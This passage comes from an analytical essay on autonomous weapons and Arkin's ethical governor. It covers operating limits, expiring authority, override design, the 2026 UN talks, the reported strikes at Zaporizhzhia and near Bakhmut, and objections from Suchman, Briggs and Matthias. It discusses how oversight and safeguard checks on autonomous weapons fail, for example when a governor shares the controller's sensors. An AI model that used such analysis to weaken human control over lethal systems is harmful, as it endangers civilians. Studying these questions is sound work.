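| Limit | Example | What the weapon must detect |
|---|---|---|
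| Area | A drone may attack only inside one valley | Its own position and the target's |
| Duration | A drone may attack for 30 minutes after launch | The time |
| Number of attacks | A drone may fire twice, then needs new permission | How often it has fired |
| Target type | An undersea weapon may attack submarines but not ships | What the target is |
| No civilians present | A drone may fire only if the valley is empty of civilians | Everyone in the valley |
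| Human intervention | An officer can stop a ship's gun | A stop signal |

A weapon can obey the limits on time and number of attacks even if it misidentifies everything in the scene. If its classifier mistakes every tractor for a tank, a limit of two attacks still restricts it to attacking two tractors. A rule that it may attack only tanks would protect none of the tractors, because that rule relies on the same classifier.

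Naval guns such as the Phalanx combine several limits. They have a short range, protect one ship and engage fast objects heading towards it, with a crew on board who can turn them off. Someone still has to keep everything else out of range. In 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's reach. (Both crew members ejected and survived.)

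Anti-missile systems on land share their airspace with more aircraft than those at sea. In March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The limit on target type failed because the system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the soldiers who could have stopped the launch had little time to question the classification.

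Restricting an undersea weapon to submarine targets can largely separate military from civilian vessels, since few submarines are civilian. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a Cold War mine moored in deep water, released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine and ignored surface ships. But undersea weapons may wait for months, during which borders, alliances and shipping routes can change. Besides improving safety, an area limit helps keep a vehicle out of another state's waters, which it may enter by drifting a few kilometres off course.

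### Supplying context before the mission

In Arkin's design, people supply much of the context before launch, and the rule checker applies the kill zones they choose as constraints. Arkin and colleagues compare this with three arrangements for armed unmanned vehicles that an earlier writer had identified. In "kill box" operations, a vehicle may fire within a marked area once it has identified a target and obtained authority to release a weapon. In the second arrangement, someone finds the target in advance, and the vehicle receives the target's location and clearance to fire on arrival. Under "command by negation", a person monitors the vehicle and can stop it.

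Arkin's design fixes the kill zones and classes of target in advance, but the system must also confirm each target during the mission.

The responsibility advisor takes the operator through four steps before the mission:

1. The operator confirms having had the required training and gives its date. The advisor checks whether any prohibitions in long-term memory have changed since then.
2. The advisor displays each obligation that authorises lethal force, with an explanation and a justification. The operator must accept them one by one by ticking a box.
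3. The advisor shows similar past missions and what expert ethicists thought of them. The operator must acknowledge having read and considered these opinions.
4. The operator gives final authorisation.

The explanations have to cover how the system establishes military necessity, identifies combatants and decides on a proportionate response. An operator who finds an explanation too brief can ask for more detail.

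Having operators accept each obligation separately helps investigators find out who authorised which kind of attack, but it is less useful for checking the situation model. An operator who ticks "Enemy convoys must be engaged" accepts a rule without confirming anything about the kill zone, such as whether the map shows every cemetery. A better checklist would also list the factual assumptions, such as "nobody lives in this valley", with who checked each one and when the check expires. Operators in a hurry might still tick every box without reading, much as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender's targets.

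### Overrides

Arkin and colleagues want the software to obey the laws of war whatever the consequences, and would leave any exception to people. They cite the philosopher Michael Walzer, who describes a view on which someone may override the laws of war only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". In their design, the system warns a commander who overrides an ethical constraint, and the commander must accept responsibility before the attack can go ahead.

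This treats an override as a decision to break the law, but a commander might more often want one because the situation model is wrong. Suppose the database still lists a clinic that moved last year, and a prohibition blocks an attack on a rocket launcher beside the empty building. Overriding the prohibition could be lawful, but it would be a war crime if the clinic were still there and the commander had ignored the evidence. The system should make the commander state which fact in the model is wrong and what evidence shows this, so that investigators can tell a correction from a decision to break the law.

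An order to stop an attack needs no such justification, because holding fire breaks none of the prohibitions. Both kinds of order require a working link to the weapon, and jamming can cut it.

### Advance control directives

People are too slow to approve each shot against a salvo of missiles, and they lose attention too easily to supervise an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders make their decisions in advance, when they have time to think, and record them in an "advance control directive". The proposal is based on the advance care directive, in which a person states what medical treatment they would want if they could no longer decide.

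Before writing a directive, commanders would work with the system during development, exercises and trials. Simulations would slow down fast systems so that people could examine each decision, and speed up slow ones so that people could follow weeks of activity at a human pace. For a swarm of drones, planners would test many risks in simulation and use the varied results to develop guidance. The proposal mainly describes how to make informed decisions, and Devitt doesn't specify the legal requirements or operating limits that a directive should contain.

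The medical comparison shows that people can make serious decisions for circumstances they won't be able to control, but it has two weaknesses. A patient mainly accepts risks to their own life, while a commander's directive endangers civilians who never agreed to it. A doctor can also see when a patient's condition isn't one the directive was meant to cover, but nobody can make that judgment for a weapon that has lost contact. A directive for a weapon would therefore need to state the conditions under which it stops applying.

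### How long an empty area stays empty

Suppose planners have established that an area contains no civilians, and that civilians then enter it at random at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that at least one enters within t hours is:

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

| Entries per hour | In 30 minutes | In 2 hours | In 6 hours | In 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1% | 4% | 11% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 18% | 45% | 91% |
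| 0.5 | 22% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |

The chance of an entry stays at or below 5% if the weapon has authority for no more than about 2.6 hours at the lowest entry rate, or about six minutes at the highest. A long mission that might be suitable in a remote mountain valley would be reckless beside a village road.

People also enter a smaller area less often. If they are equally likely to cross any part of the boundary, the entry rate is roughly proportional to the boundary's length, so halving each side of a square halves the rate.

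The formula can overstate the risk of harm, since someone who enters the area isn't necessarily near a target when the weapon fires. It can also greatly underestimate the chance of an entry if people don't arrive at random. A rate of 0.02 an hour is about 3.4 entries a week. If they all happen during one four-hour market, the rate in those hours is 0.84 an hour, and the chance of an entry during a two-hour mission is 81% instead of 4%. Fighting changes the rate as well. An attack on one village may send its residents across a valley that was empty all month, just when commanders want to use the weapon there.

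Civilians entering the area are only one possible change. A ceasefire may also begin, or the crew of a tank may surrender.

### Who checks the condition

A planner who draws a kill zone and authorises attacks on vehicles inside it is making a prediction about every vehicle that will match the target description. The planner can't know which car will turn into the zone an hour after launch. As with the prototype's table of acceptable harm, a person still makes the judgement, but makes it earlier and for a whole class of targets.

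The weapon's own sensors could check the area again before each attack, but the weapon would then need the perception that the limits were supposed to make less important. Alternatively, a second drone could send video to a person, who could probably notice a bus and stop 20 weapons more easily than approve 20 separate attacks. This arrangement is promising while the link works. But if the person can see each target well enough to verify it, there is less reason to let the weapon select targets at all.

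Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that once an enemy has jammed a drone, only the instructions people gave before launch remain relevant to liability. The operators may never have seen the object the drone attacks, so he thinks they could escape responsibility for violations. This worry is reasonable for war crimes that require intent, but the duty to take precautions also applies to planning, so someone who launches the weapon without good grounds for thinking the area is clear may already have broken the law.

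In the open ocean, much of the judgement becomes unnecessary. Almost nothing civilian flies just above the waves towards a warship at the speed of a missile, so a few measurements may be enough to tell whether an object is civilian. They are rarely enough for a vehicle on a road, and hardly ever for a person.

### Authority that expires

Defenders can answer the problem of changing conditions with short time limits. They can also make the weapon lose its authority to fire when a condition lapses. For example, an observer could send a message every few minutes confirming that the area is still clear, and the governor could apply this prohibition:

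NOT AreaRecentlyConfirmedClear

A missing message would then block an attack. With an entry rate of 0.5 an hour, a message would have to be less than about six minutes old to keep the chance of an entry since the last check below 5%. A two-hour mission would need about 20 messages. The check also fails if the observer overlooks someone, but the observer might notice that person at the next check.

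The difficulty is jamming, which is one of the main reasons armies want weapons that can select targets without a link. If the weapon loses its authority whenever the link fails, the enemy can disarm it with a jammer. A time limit set at launch avoids this. A drone that needs 20 minutes to reach its target could have authority for 25 minutes and then lose it, whether or not anyone can contact it. In those 25 minutes, the chance of an entry is less than 1% at the lowest rate in the table but about 19% at the highest. Attacks without a link are therefore much easier to justify in places where hardly anyone goes.

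Jamming can also cause an area limit to fail, because it affects satellite navigation. A drone that has lost its position could wrongly calculate that it is still inside the kill zone. It should lose its authority to attack once it can no longer establish where it is.

A weapon also needs a safe default for when its authorisation ends. The UN expert group's December 2025 draft lists timely deactivation and mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. A mine on the seabed can switch itself off, but a drone carrying explosives over a town still has to land or crash somewhere. The draft also requires that the weapon be unable to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Otherwise the software could widen the limits people had set.

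### US policy and the ICRC's limits

US Directive 3000.09 already contains a version of expiring authority. Under the 2023 edition, autonomous weapons should complete engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. If they can't, they should end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The directive doesn't set maximum times or distances, so the protection it offers depends on what commanders and operators intend. It also requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and a senior review of many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and vessels against objects such as missiles are exempt from this review, which fits the argument that these weapons face simpler situations.

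This edition may soon be replaced. According to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The Washington Post, President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days. That report and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* both say the government had not released a new edition by late September.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter limits on what a weapon may attack. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't pose a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers. Devitt notes that the ICRC has also called for effective human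 supervision, with people able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

For other targets, the committee would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. These are less likely to become civilian objects between launch and attack than objects targeted only because of their use, purpose or location. The committee gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but has returned to purely civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

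This restriction removes much of the need to know a target's history. But it doesn't solve the problem of proportionality, since a tank may be parked beside a full bus, or of perception, since the weapon must still recognise the tank. It would also prevent some lawful attacks, such as one on a lorry full of ammunition. That seems acceptable, because a force could still attack the lorry with a weapon whose target a person had selected.

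### The UN talks

The UN expert group had agreed by 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 draft also called for limits on the number of engagements, a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects". The July 2026 draft no longer contained the restriction on targets, according to the committee's working paper.

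The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. IANS, citing The Washington Post, reports that US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. They removed requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", that users take ethics into account, and that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch says the final text also dropped references to explainability, traceability and the design and development of these weapons. The text still requires human control and judgement for compliance with the law. These accounts don't mention the limits on area, duration and number of engagements, so they don't show whether those limits survived.

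Removing predictability especially weakens the case for operating limits, because a planner can judge whether an area is simple enough for a weapon only by predicting what the weapon will do there. Human review of targets would have been a much larger change and, depending on its wording, could have ruled out most attacks in which the weapon selects the target after launch.

凤凰网 points out that the 2023 US directive contains provisions similar to several that the diplomats removed. A government may accept a rule as its own policy, which it can revise alone, and still oppose the same rule in an international text.

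States also disagree about what the remaining words mean. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Russia saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the expert group's session that the references to control and judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. On this reading, a commander who drew a kill zone and then lost contact with the weapon might still have exercised enough control.

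At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, but did not commit to binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The expert group may recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, and the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said this possibility is "still open", according to Anews. In October, 163 states supported a call in the General Assembly's First Committee to negotiate an instrument, but the convention works by consensus, so any one state can block one.

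### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) cautions that public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. Activists quoted by CNA say that drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but that such use isn't yet widespread.

In one reported case, a Russian drone strike killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. According to Outlook India's account of a New York Times investigation, operators directed the drone to the station and its software then selected the object to attack, believed to be propane tanks. Investigators who examined the wreckage identified an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, and software that appeared to use visual recognition.

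According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, however, the operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks, so people chose the category of target as well as the place. He adds that the drone had no link to an operator, failed to clear a building and exploded near civilians who were sheltering.

The deaths and the recovered computer are the best-supported facts. The claim that the software selected the tanks comes from Ukrainian officials, specialists and forensic investigators, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. The wreckage is good evidence of what the drone could do, but weaker evidence of what its software did on that flight.

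An area limit alone wouldn't have protected anyone in this case, because civilians were likely to be in the area. Restricting targets to military objectives by nature would have excluded the fuel tanks, since a petrol station is normally a civilian object. If the drone exploded early because it failed to clear a building, even a correct decision about the tanks might not have saved the people nearby. Planners therefore need to consider everyone along the approach to a target as well as those beside it.

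### The test near Bakhmut

The other case is a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in about 2024. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that ten autonomous drones struck a field and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people killed by such drones. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets and that in the selected area "we know everything will be dead".

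This claim comes from a drone maker who has an interest in presenting the drones as effective, and it gives no details of how the software identified anyone. If the remark is literally true, the people who selected the field made the distinction between soldiers and civilians, and the drones attacked whoever was there. On a front line that civilians have left, being in a certain field can be strong evidence that someone is a soldier, but it doesn't show whether that soldier has surrendered or is lying wounded.

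Ukraine's newer interceptor drones leave less to the software. The defence ministry said in June 2026 that an operator selects an incoming attack drone and orders the engagement, and the interceptor can then guide itself to the target. By that description, the interceptor isn't an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. Its target is also an uncrewed aircraft, so there is nobody aboard who could surrender.

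## Does the governor assume the understanding it needs?

The governor does assume the understanding it needs, as Arkin's group acknowledged. In 2009 the group called accurate discrimination of targets "a major assumption" of its research, and in 2012 Arkin and colleagues conceded that this was not yet possible in most situations. They expected improvements to come from faster processing, better sensors, and networked forces that could collect data from far more vantage points than a person could handle.

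Such advances make it plausible that a robot will one day spot a rifle sooner than a soldier, but they don't show how the robot would conclude from the data that a man has surrendered. Arkin (2014), in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, left open how far robots without full human moral faculties could match soldiers in following the law.

Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, uses the governor to argue that someone or something must classify a situation in its context before any coded rule can apply, and that this classification doesn't simply follow from an existing scheme. She still thinks robots might one day be statistically better soldiers, and points to radiology, where software already classifies better than most experts. That comparison is too favorable to the weapon. A biopsy or a later scan can show whether the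 radiology software was right, so its developers can correct it, but there is often no equivalent check after an air strike.

Critics who say the governor assumes too much may mean that its perception is too poor, that it can't work out which facts matter, that legal terms don't translate into testable conditions, or that it isn't a moral check at all. The difference matters for policy. If the problem is only that today's software makes too many mistakes, better software would fix it. But *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes critics who think the fundamental technical nature of autonomous weapons prevents them from satisfying distinction, which would make their use unlawful however well commanders behaved.

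### Perception and better sensors

In Scientific American, Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, made the objection about perception. He said that the law requires attackers to tell combatants from noncombatants and that he could "see no way that autonomous robots can deliver this for us".

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, wrote *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016) as a briefing for the UN experts. She accepts that cameras and infrared sensors may identify something as a human being. But they can't make the distinctions among people that the law requires, especially when fighters don't wear uniforms. Face and gait recognition need a database of known people to match against, and behavioural profiles produce false positives.

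One reply is that sensors and software will improve. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), from a Washington think tank, argues that it makes little sense to ban weapons because of the limits of today's technology, and mentions self-driving cars that avoid pedestrians. This is a fair point against a permanent ban that rests only on current error rates, but it gives no reason to use a weapon before the technology improves. The car also has an easier task, because it can treat everyone in the road alike and doesn't have to establish whom it may kill.

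Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, extrapolate from technical trends and expect weapons to learn to distinguish combatants reliably. They say they are arguing that such weapons are desirable, not that they are feasible, so they don't try to answer Noel Sharkey's objection. They also point out that computerised weapons already engage targets more accurately than people can. Accurate aim spares bystanders but doesn't protect a farmer whom the software has classified as a fighter.

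Better sensors should help most with facts that have a visible sign, such as raised hands. To learn of other facts, such as a ceasefire, a soldier also depends on what people have told him.

### The frame problem

Even with perfect sensors, the system would have to work out which of the thousands of things it detected are relevant to the decision. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs observes that work on ethical machines, including Arkin's, has assumed that the robot already has answers to questions such as whether a soldier is surrendering.

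To show how hard it is to supply such answers, Briggs imagines a robot with one trivial rule, that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. When the operator orders it to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else, the robot refuses. The operator then steers the robot to face the tower and orders it to go straight, and it drives through the cans. Nobody had programmed it to infer that driving forward would destroy whatever was in front of it.

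An engineer can easily add that inference, but must also foresee that the red tower might be hidden behind another tower, or that a neighbouring tower might topple into it. If the robot can also throw things, move towers and repaint them, the engineer has many more cases to foresee. Adding every inference that might be relevant causes a different failure. The robot then has too many consequences to work through before it moves, since ten possible moves at each step give a million sequences of six moves.

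This is the frame problem in the broad sense that the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave it, the problem of how a machine can consider what matters without first considering everything. (In AI research the term originally meant something narrower, how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged.)

The governor has a similar weakness because it checks only lethal actions. A drone that shines a laser on a building releases no weapon, but another aircraft's bomb may follow the laser there. The governor would check the drone's use of the laser only if an engineer had thought to classify it as lethal.

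Briggs then considers an operator who lies to the robot. One version of the robot accepts whatever people tell it, so the operator claims that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is green. The next version relies on its own sensors, so the operator claims that the owner has given him the tower. A third rejects everything the operator says after any unethical order. This version is hard to fool, but it becomes useless if he gives such an order by mistake, because it then ignores his explanation. To do better, the robot would have to infer what the operator knows and intends. Briggs cites work by Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello on the same need in counter-insurgency and peacekeeping, where telling combatants from noncombatants requires analyzing people's intentions.

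Briggs concludes that nothing in principle prevents a solution, though it may be far off. Since then, learned models have probably made the soda can problem much easier. A current language model has learned a great deal of ordinary knowledge about what happens when one thing runs into another, without anyone writing it down as rules. But the gaps that *WARBENCH* found suggest that such a model may not reliably detect the one unusual fact that matters in a war zone.

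### A funeral on the road

The prototype spared the funeral in its test because the funeral took place in a mapped cemetery. Suppose a drone finds a funeral procession on a country road, inside a kill zone, with no mapped cemetery nearby. About 40 people are walking behind a slow pickup truck, and twelve of them are enemy fighters carrying rifles. Something long, wrapped in cloth, lies in the back of the truck.

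The perception system classifies the whole group as a muster of enemy soldiers, with a certainty of 0.97. "Target is near a cultural landmark" is false, so that prohibition doesn't apply, but the obligation to engage musters does. The harm estimate could still stop the attack, but the system has counted all 40 people as soldiers, so its estimate of civilian casualties is zero.

The missing assertion that would change the result is "about 28 of these people are civilians". At the low military necessity in Arkin's scenarios, an accurate count should make the expected harm unacceptable. The funeral is evidence for that count, but asserting "target is a funeral procession" would have no effect by itself, because none of the prototype's published rules mentions funerals. The law also doesn't protect fighters just because they are attending one. Whether an attack is lawful depends on who in the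 group is a lawful target, how many other people it would hurt, and whether waiting would spare them.

| Possible source | What it could supply | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Map or no-strike list | Nothing about the procession | It lists fixed places |
| Object detector | "Person", "rifle", "truck" | It may have no class for a shrouded body, or mistake one for a weapon |
| Vision-language model | "People are following a truck that carries a body" | It may leave this out, and its stated confidence is unreliable |
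| Record of earlier movements | The group came from a house and then a mosque | The drone must have been watching since the morning |
| Person watching the video | "This looks like a funeral" | The link may be down or the time too short |
| Local contact | Who died and who is attending | Someone must pass this on before the attack |

The last two sources are the most promising, but a drone that has lost its link has neither. A sharper camera might even make matters worse. If it showed the rifles more clearly, the system's certainty that it had found a muster would rise, while the wrapped shape might remain unidentified.

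If the force added a rule about funerals, it would also need one for wedding parties that fire into the air, another for refugees with an armed escort, and so on. It seems better to encode the law's few general questions, such as who is a civilian, and apply them to every group. That keeps the list of rules short, which partly answers the frame problem. But the problem then moves from the rule checker to the evidence generator, because no one can list in advance all the evidence that might help to answer those questions. In this case it includes the walking pace, the wrapped shape and yesterday's battle.

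### Legal terms without fixed conditions

Suchman's main argument is that military rules always need interpretation in a particular situation. This would apply even to a machine that perceived everything and knew what to consider. The people who write the rules leave them somewhat vague on purpose, because nobody can know the conditions of combat in advance, and they rely on soldiers to judge how a rule applies. A machine's designer, however, must specify unambiguously when it should act. Encoding the rules therefore leaves out the judgment needed to apply them, because the rules don't describe it.

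Suchman's central example is the word "civilian". She says that the 1949 Geneva Convention calls for "common sense" and that the 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Neither gives a programmer an algorithm for recognizing a civilian. She also cites the philosopher Peter Asaro's reminder that humanitarian law is a diverse collection of treaties, agreements and domestic laws, which is far from a software specification.

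Arkin's view that many rules are explicit enough for simple logic, which he repeated in an interview on Robohub, holds for a kill zone, because that is just a set of coordinates. It is much less true of a rule of engagement from Kosovo that Arkin reproduced in his own work. As Amanda Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, recounts, the rule let soldiers use minimum force, including opening fire, against someone who "unlawfully commits or is about to commit an act which endangers life", if there was no other way to prevent it. To encode this rule, an engineer would need at least these assertions:

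- the act endangers life
- the act is unlawful, so the person isn't, for example, a police officer making an arrest
- the person is about to commit it
- nothing short of this force would prevent it.

A sensor might help establish the first condition. The third concerns an intention, and the fourth concerns what would happen if the soldiers shouted a warning or stepped back. Writing the rule in logic is easy, but it doesn't give the governor a way to determine whether these conditions are met.

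MacIntosh (2017) argues that law and morality have a structure like that of automata, and that deploying a robot isn't much different, ethically, from deploying a soldier, because in both cases people rely on an agent they no longer directly control. This is a reasonable account of delegation, but a commander who posts a soldier at a checkpoint relies on someone who has spent a lifetime learning how frightened, angry or confused people behave. The analogy doesn't show that a machine has any equivalent understanding.

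The weakest step in Suchman's argument is the claim that a machine needs an unambiguous specification. Neural networks learn to recognise chairs from examples, even though nobody can write a complete definition of a chair. Suchman replies in a footnote that learning algorithms still depend on specified data formats and aren't open to whatever might turn up. This reply is weaker now than in 2016 because models accept images and ordinary language together. Her statement that there was no evidence of progress on situational awareness is also dated, since some of these models can describe a funeral.

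However, someone has to label the examples a network learns from. Lawyers would agree that a soldier firing a mortar is a lawful target and that a baby isn't, but they disagree about a farmer who buries a bomb on Monday and ploughs on Tuesday. If three lawyers label him a civilian on Tuesday and two label him a combatant, a network can learn to reproduce the majority view, but no test can show that the majority was right.

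Suchman limits her argument to human targets and objects with people in them, such as buildings and vehicles. She excludes defensive systems that respond to unambiguous signals from an uncrewed device, so her argument doesn't apply to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

### Is it a moral check at all?

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias objects to the whole idea of a governor and calls the metaphor "dangerously misleading". A steam engine's owner has no reason to oppose its governor, since nobody gains from an engine that runs out of control. But a force that wants to destroy a target may well oppose software that forbids it, and Matthias argues that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible. The military can also adjust or override the governor when it considers the necessity great enough. Amanda Sharkey reports that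 Matthias concludes "ethical advisor" would be a better name.

The clash is real, but it doesn't make self-restraint impossible. Armed forces do restrain themselves with no-strike lists and legal advisers, partly because they can lose allies and public support over unlawful attacks. The argument does show that a safeguard is weak if the same organisation writes the rules, holds both override keys and investigates the overrides.

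Matthias also argues that morality needs conscience and the possibility of dissent. The governor can block an attack that breaks its rules, perhaps more reliably than a frightened soldier would, but it can't object to the rules themselves. If a force's orders defined every man of fighting age in a district as a combatant, a soldier might refuse to carry them out. The governor would apply the definition, and the legal prohibitions in its long-term memory wouldn't protect the men, because they would no longer count as civilians.

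Reisener and Lehr interviewed Matthias about the source of those rules in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (2012). He gave an example from the Kosovo rules in Arkin's book, where one rule protects civilians and civilian objects and another makes an enemy aircraft flying in enemy territory a legitimate target. Matthias reads the second rule as covering airliners, which would contradict the first.

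Arkin's rule checker could handle this contradiction, because any prohibition that applies overrides an obligation. An airliner would be safe as long as the system had classified it as civilian, so the result again depends on perception. The contradiction is therefore a smaller problem for the software than Matthias suggests. His reading is also doubtful, because "enemy aircraft" may mean only military aircraft.

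Matthias's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. A small group of officers writes the rules of engagement, and outsiders can't check whether the program follows them. He wants the program to be made public. He also wants independent parties to build the moral software, because an impartial rule would sometimes favour the enemy and the military has no interest in that. Publishing the program would show an enemy how to exploit the governor, for instance by parking launchers wherever it forbids attacks. Independent inspectors with security clearance could examine the code without publishing it, although the public would then have to trust the inspectors.

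Some of this dispute comes from the word "ethical". Amanda Sharkey thinks researchers use such words without enough justification for behaviour that often has more to do with safety. She suggests the governor may belong in the same category as a cash machine, which dispenses the right amount because its designers built it to. Umbrello and colleagues, who favour "ethical" weapons, define them as weapons that follow the laws of war and rules of engagement. Under that definition the governor doesn't need a conscience, so its supporters can't use the definition to claim that it has one.

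### What an imperfect check can block

Defenders can reply that a check is worth having even if its information is imperfect. Suppose the controller proposes 100 unlawful attacks, and the governor recognises the relevant fact in 90 of them. Even with perfect logic, it can block only those 90, because the rule checker can't distinguish the other 10 from lawful attacks. Raising recognition from 90% to 95% would block five more.

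This calculation assumes that a suitable rule exists, that the system applies its terms correctly and that nobody overrides the result. Including these conditions gives each objection its own place. If each one holds 90% of the time, given that the ones above it hold, the number of blocked attacks falls as follows:

| What must go right | Whose objection concerns it | Still blocked, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
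| The rules cover this kind of wrong | Briggs | 90 |
| The system perceives the relevant fact | Noel Sharkey | 81 |
| It applies the legal term correctly | Suchman | 73 |
| Nobody wrongly overrides the block | Matthias | 66 |

The software must then evaluate the formula correctly, the only step the prototype's cemetery test really examined. Suchman borrows a similar distinction from David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised the US missile defence plan of the 1980s, between software's ability to carry out its specification correctly and its ability to determine whether the specification applies. She writes that simulation can test the first ability but can never definitively establish the second.

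The 90% figure for perception may also be far too high, because the controller and the governor often share sensors. Suppose 60 of the 100 unlawful proposals arise because the classifier labelled civilians as combatants. A governor that uses the same classifier will make the same error and block none of the 60. The other 40 are attacks on real combatants beside a hospital, and the governor recognises the hospital in 90% of them. It therefore blocks 36 of the 100 attacks, and 64 go ahead.

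Arkin's tests avoided this difficulty because the controller's proposals were unlawful for reasons other than misidentification. In practice, a second source of information with different faults would help. If a separate sensor exposed half of the 60 misidentifications, the governor would block 66 attacks instead of 36.

Blocking 36 is still better than blocking none, as long as the governor doesn't change how often the force attacks. If commanders trusted it enough to launch more than about 1.6 times as many attacks of the same kind, there would be more unlawful attacks than before. With 90 blocked, the force could launch up to ten times as many attacks before losing the benefit.

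### When holding fire is a safe default

Arkin's group also proposes handling poor information by having the robot hold fire when it is uncertain. This works only if the system detects its uncertainty. In the procession case, the certainty was 0.97 and no assertion was obviously missing, so nothing would have made the drone hold fire.

Holding fire is usually safe legally, because the law of war forbids some attacks but doesn't generally require any. It does little harm when the target is a parked tank that will still be there in an hour, but it may do great harm when the weapon is protecting someone. If a ship's gun delays firing at an incoming missile, the missile can destroy the ship, and if a drone delays while a militia advances on a village, the militia may kill the villagers.

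A refusal can also lead to a worse attack. Suppose a governor blocks 100 attacks. Ten are unlawful and would each have killed five civilians, so blocking them saves 50 people. The other 90 are lawful and would have killed no civilians. If commanders respond to 30 of these refusals by shelling the same targets, and each bombardment kills two civilians, 60 people die. That is ten more than if the governor had been switched off, even though it worked as its designers intended. A force could prevent this by requiring any replacement attack to pass a check at least as strict.

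Refusing to fire by default therefore suits situations where the target can wait and the force accepts the refusal. When lives depend on firing quickly, there is a stronger case for having a person who can intervene.

### A fair comparison with soldiers

Arkin's hypothesis compares robots with human soldiers rather than with a perfect standard. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* adds that such robots should be introduced only in a restricted, careful and graded way. Umbrello and colleagues point out that fatigue also makes soldiers shoot less accurately.

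Human failings are a good reason not to demand perfection from a machine, but it matters which humans we compare it with. Noel Sharkey (2012) notes that fear plays a smaller part in fighting the further a soldier is from the enemy. The human alternative to an autonomous armed drone is often an operator at a desk hundreds of miles away who, like the machine, has no need to shoot in self-defence. If we compare the machine with an exhausted rifleman instead, we credit it with advantages that distance already gives the remote operator.

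The error rate per attack can also mislead, because it ignores how often soldiers and robots fire. Sharkey cites the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that only 15 to 20% of American riflemen in the Second World War were able or willing to fire. Historians have disputed Marshall's figures, but if many soldiers do hold back, a robot could have a lower error rate and still make more wrongful attacks. Suppose soldiers fire in 200 of 1,000 encounters and 10% of those attacks wrongly hit civilians, which makes 20 wrongful attacks. A robot with half the error rate that fires in 900 encounters would make 45, more than twice as many.

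A fair test would give people and machines the same scenes, sensor data, outside intelligence and time. It would count attacks on civilians, missed threats and total harm. The scenes would need to include processions and surrenders as well as tanks in open ground, in roughly the proportions in which a force meets them.

The trial should also include people with a governor, since a governor could check attacks proposed by people too. Suppose 6% of the attacks that people propose are unlawful, compared with 8% for the machine, and a governor blocks half the unlawful attacks from either. The machine with a governor would then carry out unlawful attacks at a rate of 4%, compared with 6% for people without a governor and 3% for people with one. The usual comparison leaves out people with a governor, so the machine looks better only because of a safeguard that people could also use.

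### Shortfalls, limits and misreadings

Noel Sharkey's objection concerns what machines cannot do at present. A machine could in principle recognise raised hands better than a soldier does, and Arkin's reasons for expecting improvement are sensible but limited. Cameras cannot detect facts that leave no visible trace, and progress in establishing those facts will depend more on communications and records than on perception.

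Briggs treats the frame problem as unsolved rather than unsolvable. But I think it is a practical limit for a governor whose engineers write every relevant inference by hand, because they will always leave something out. Learned models offer a way around this limit, but they make it harder to know what has been left out.

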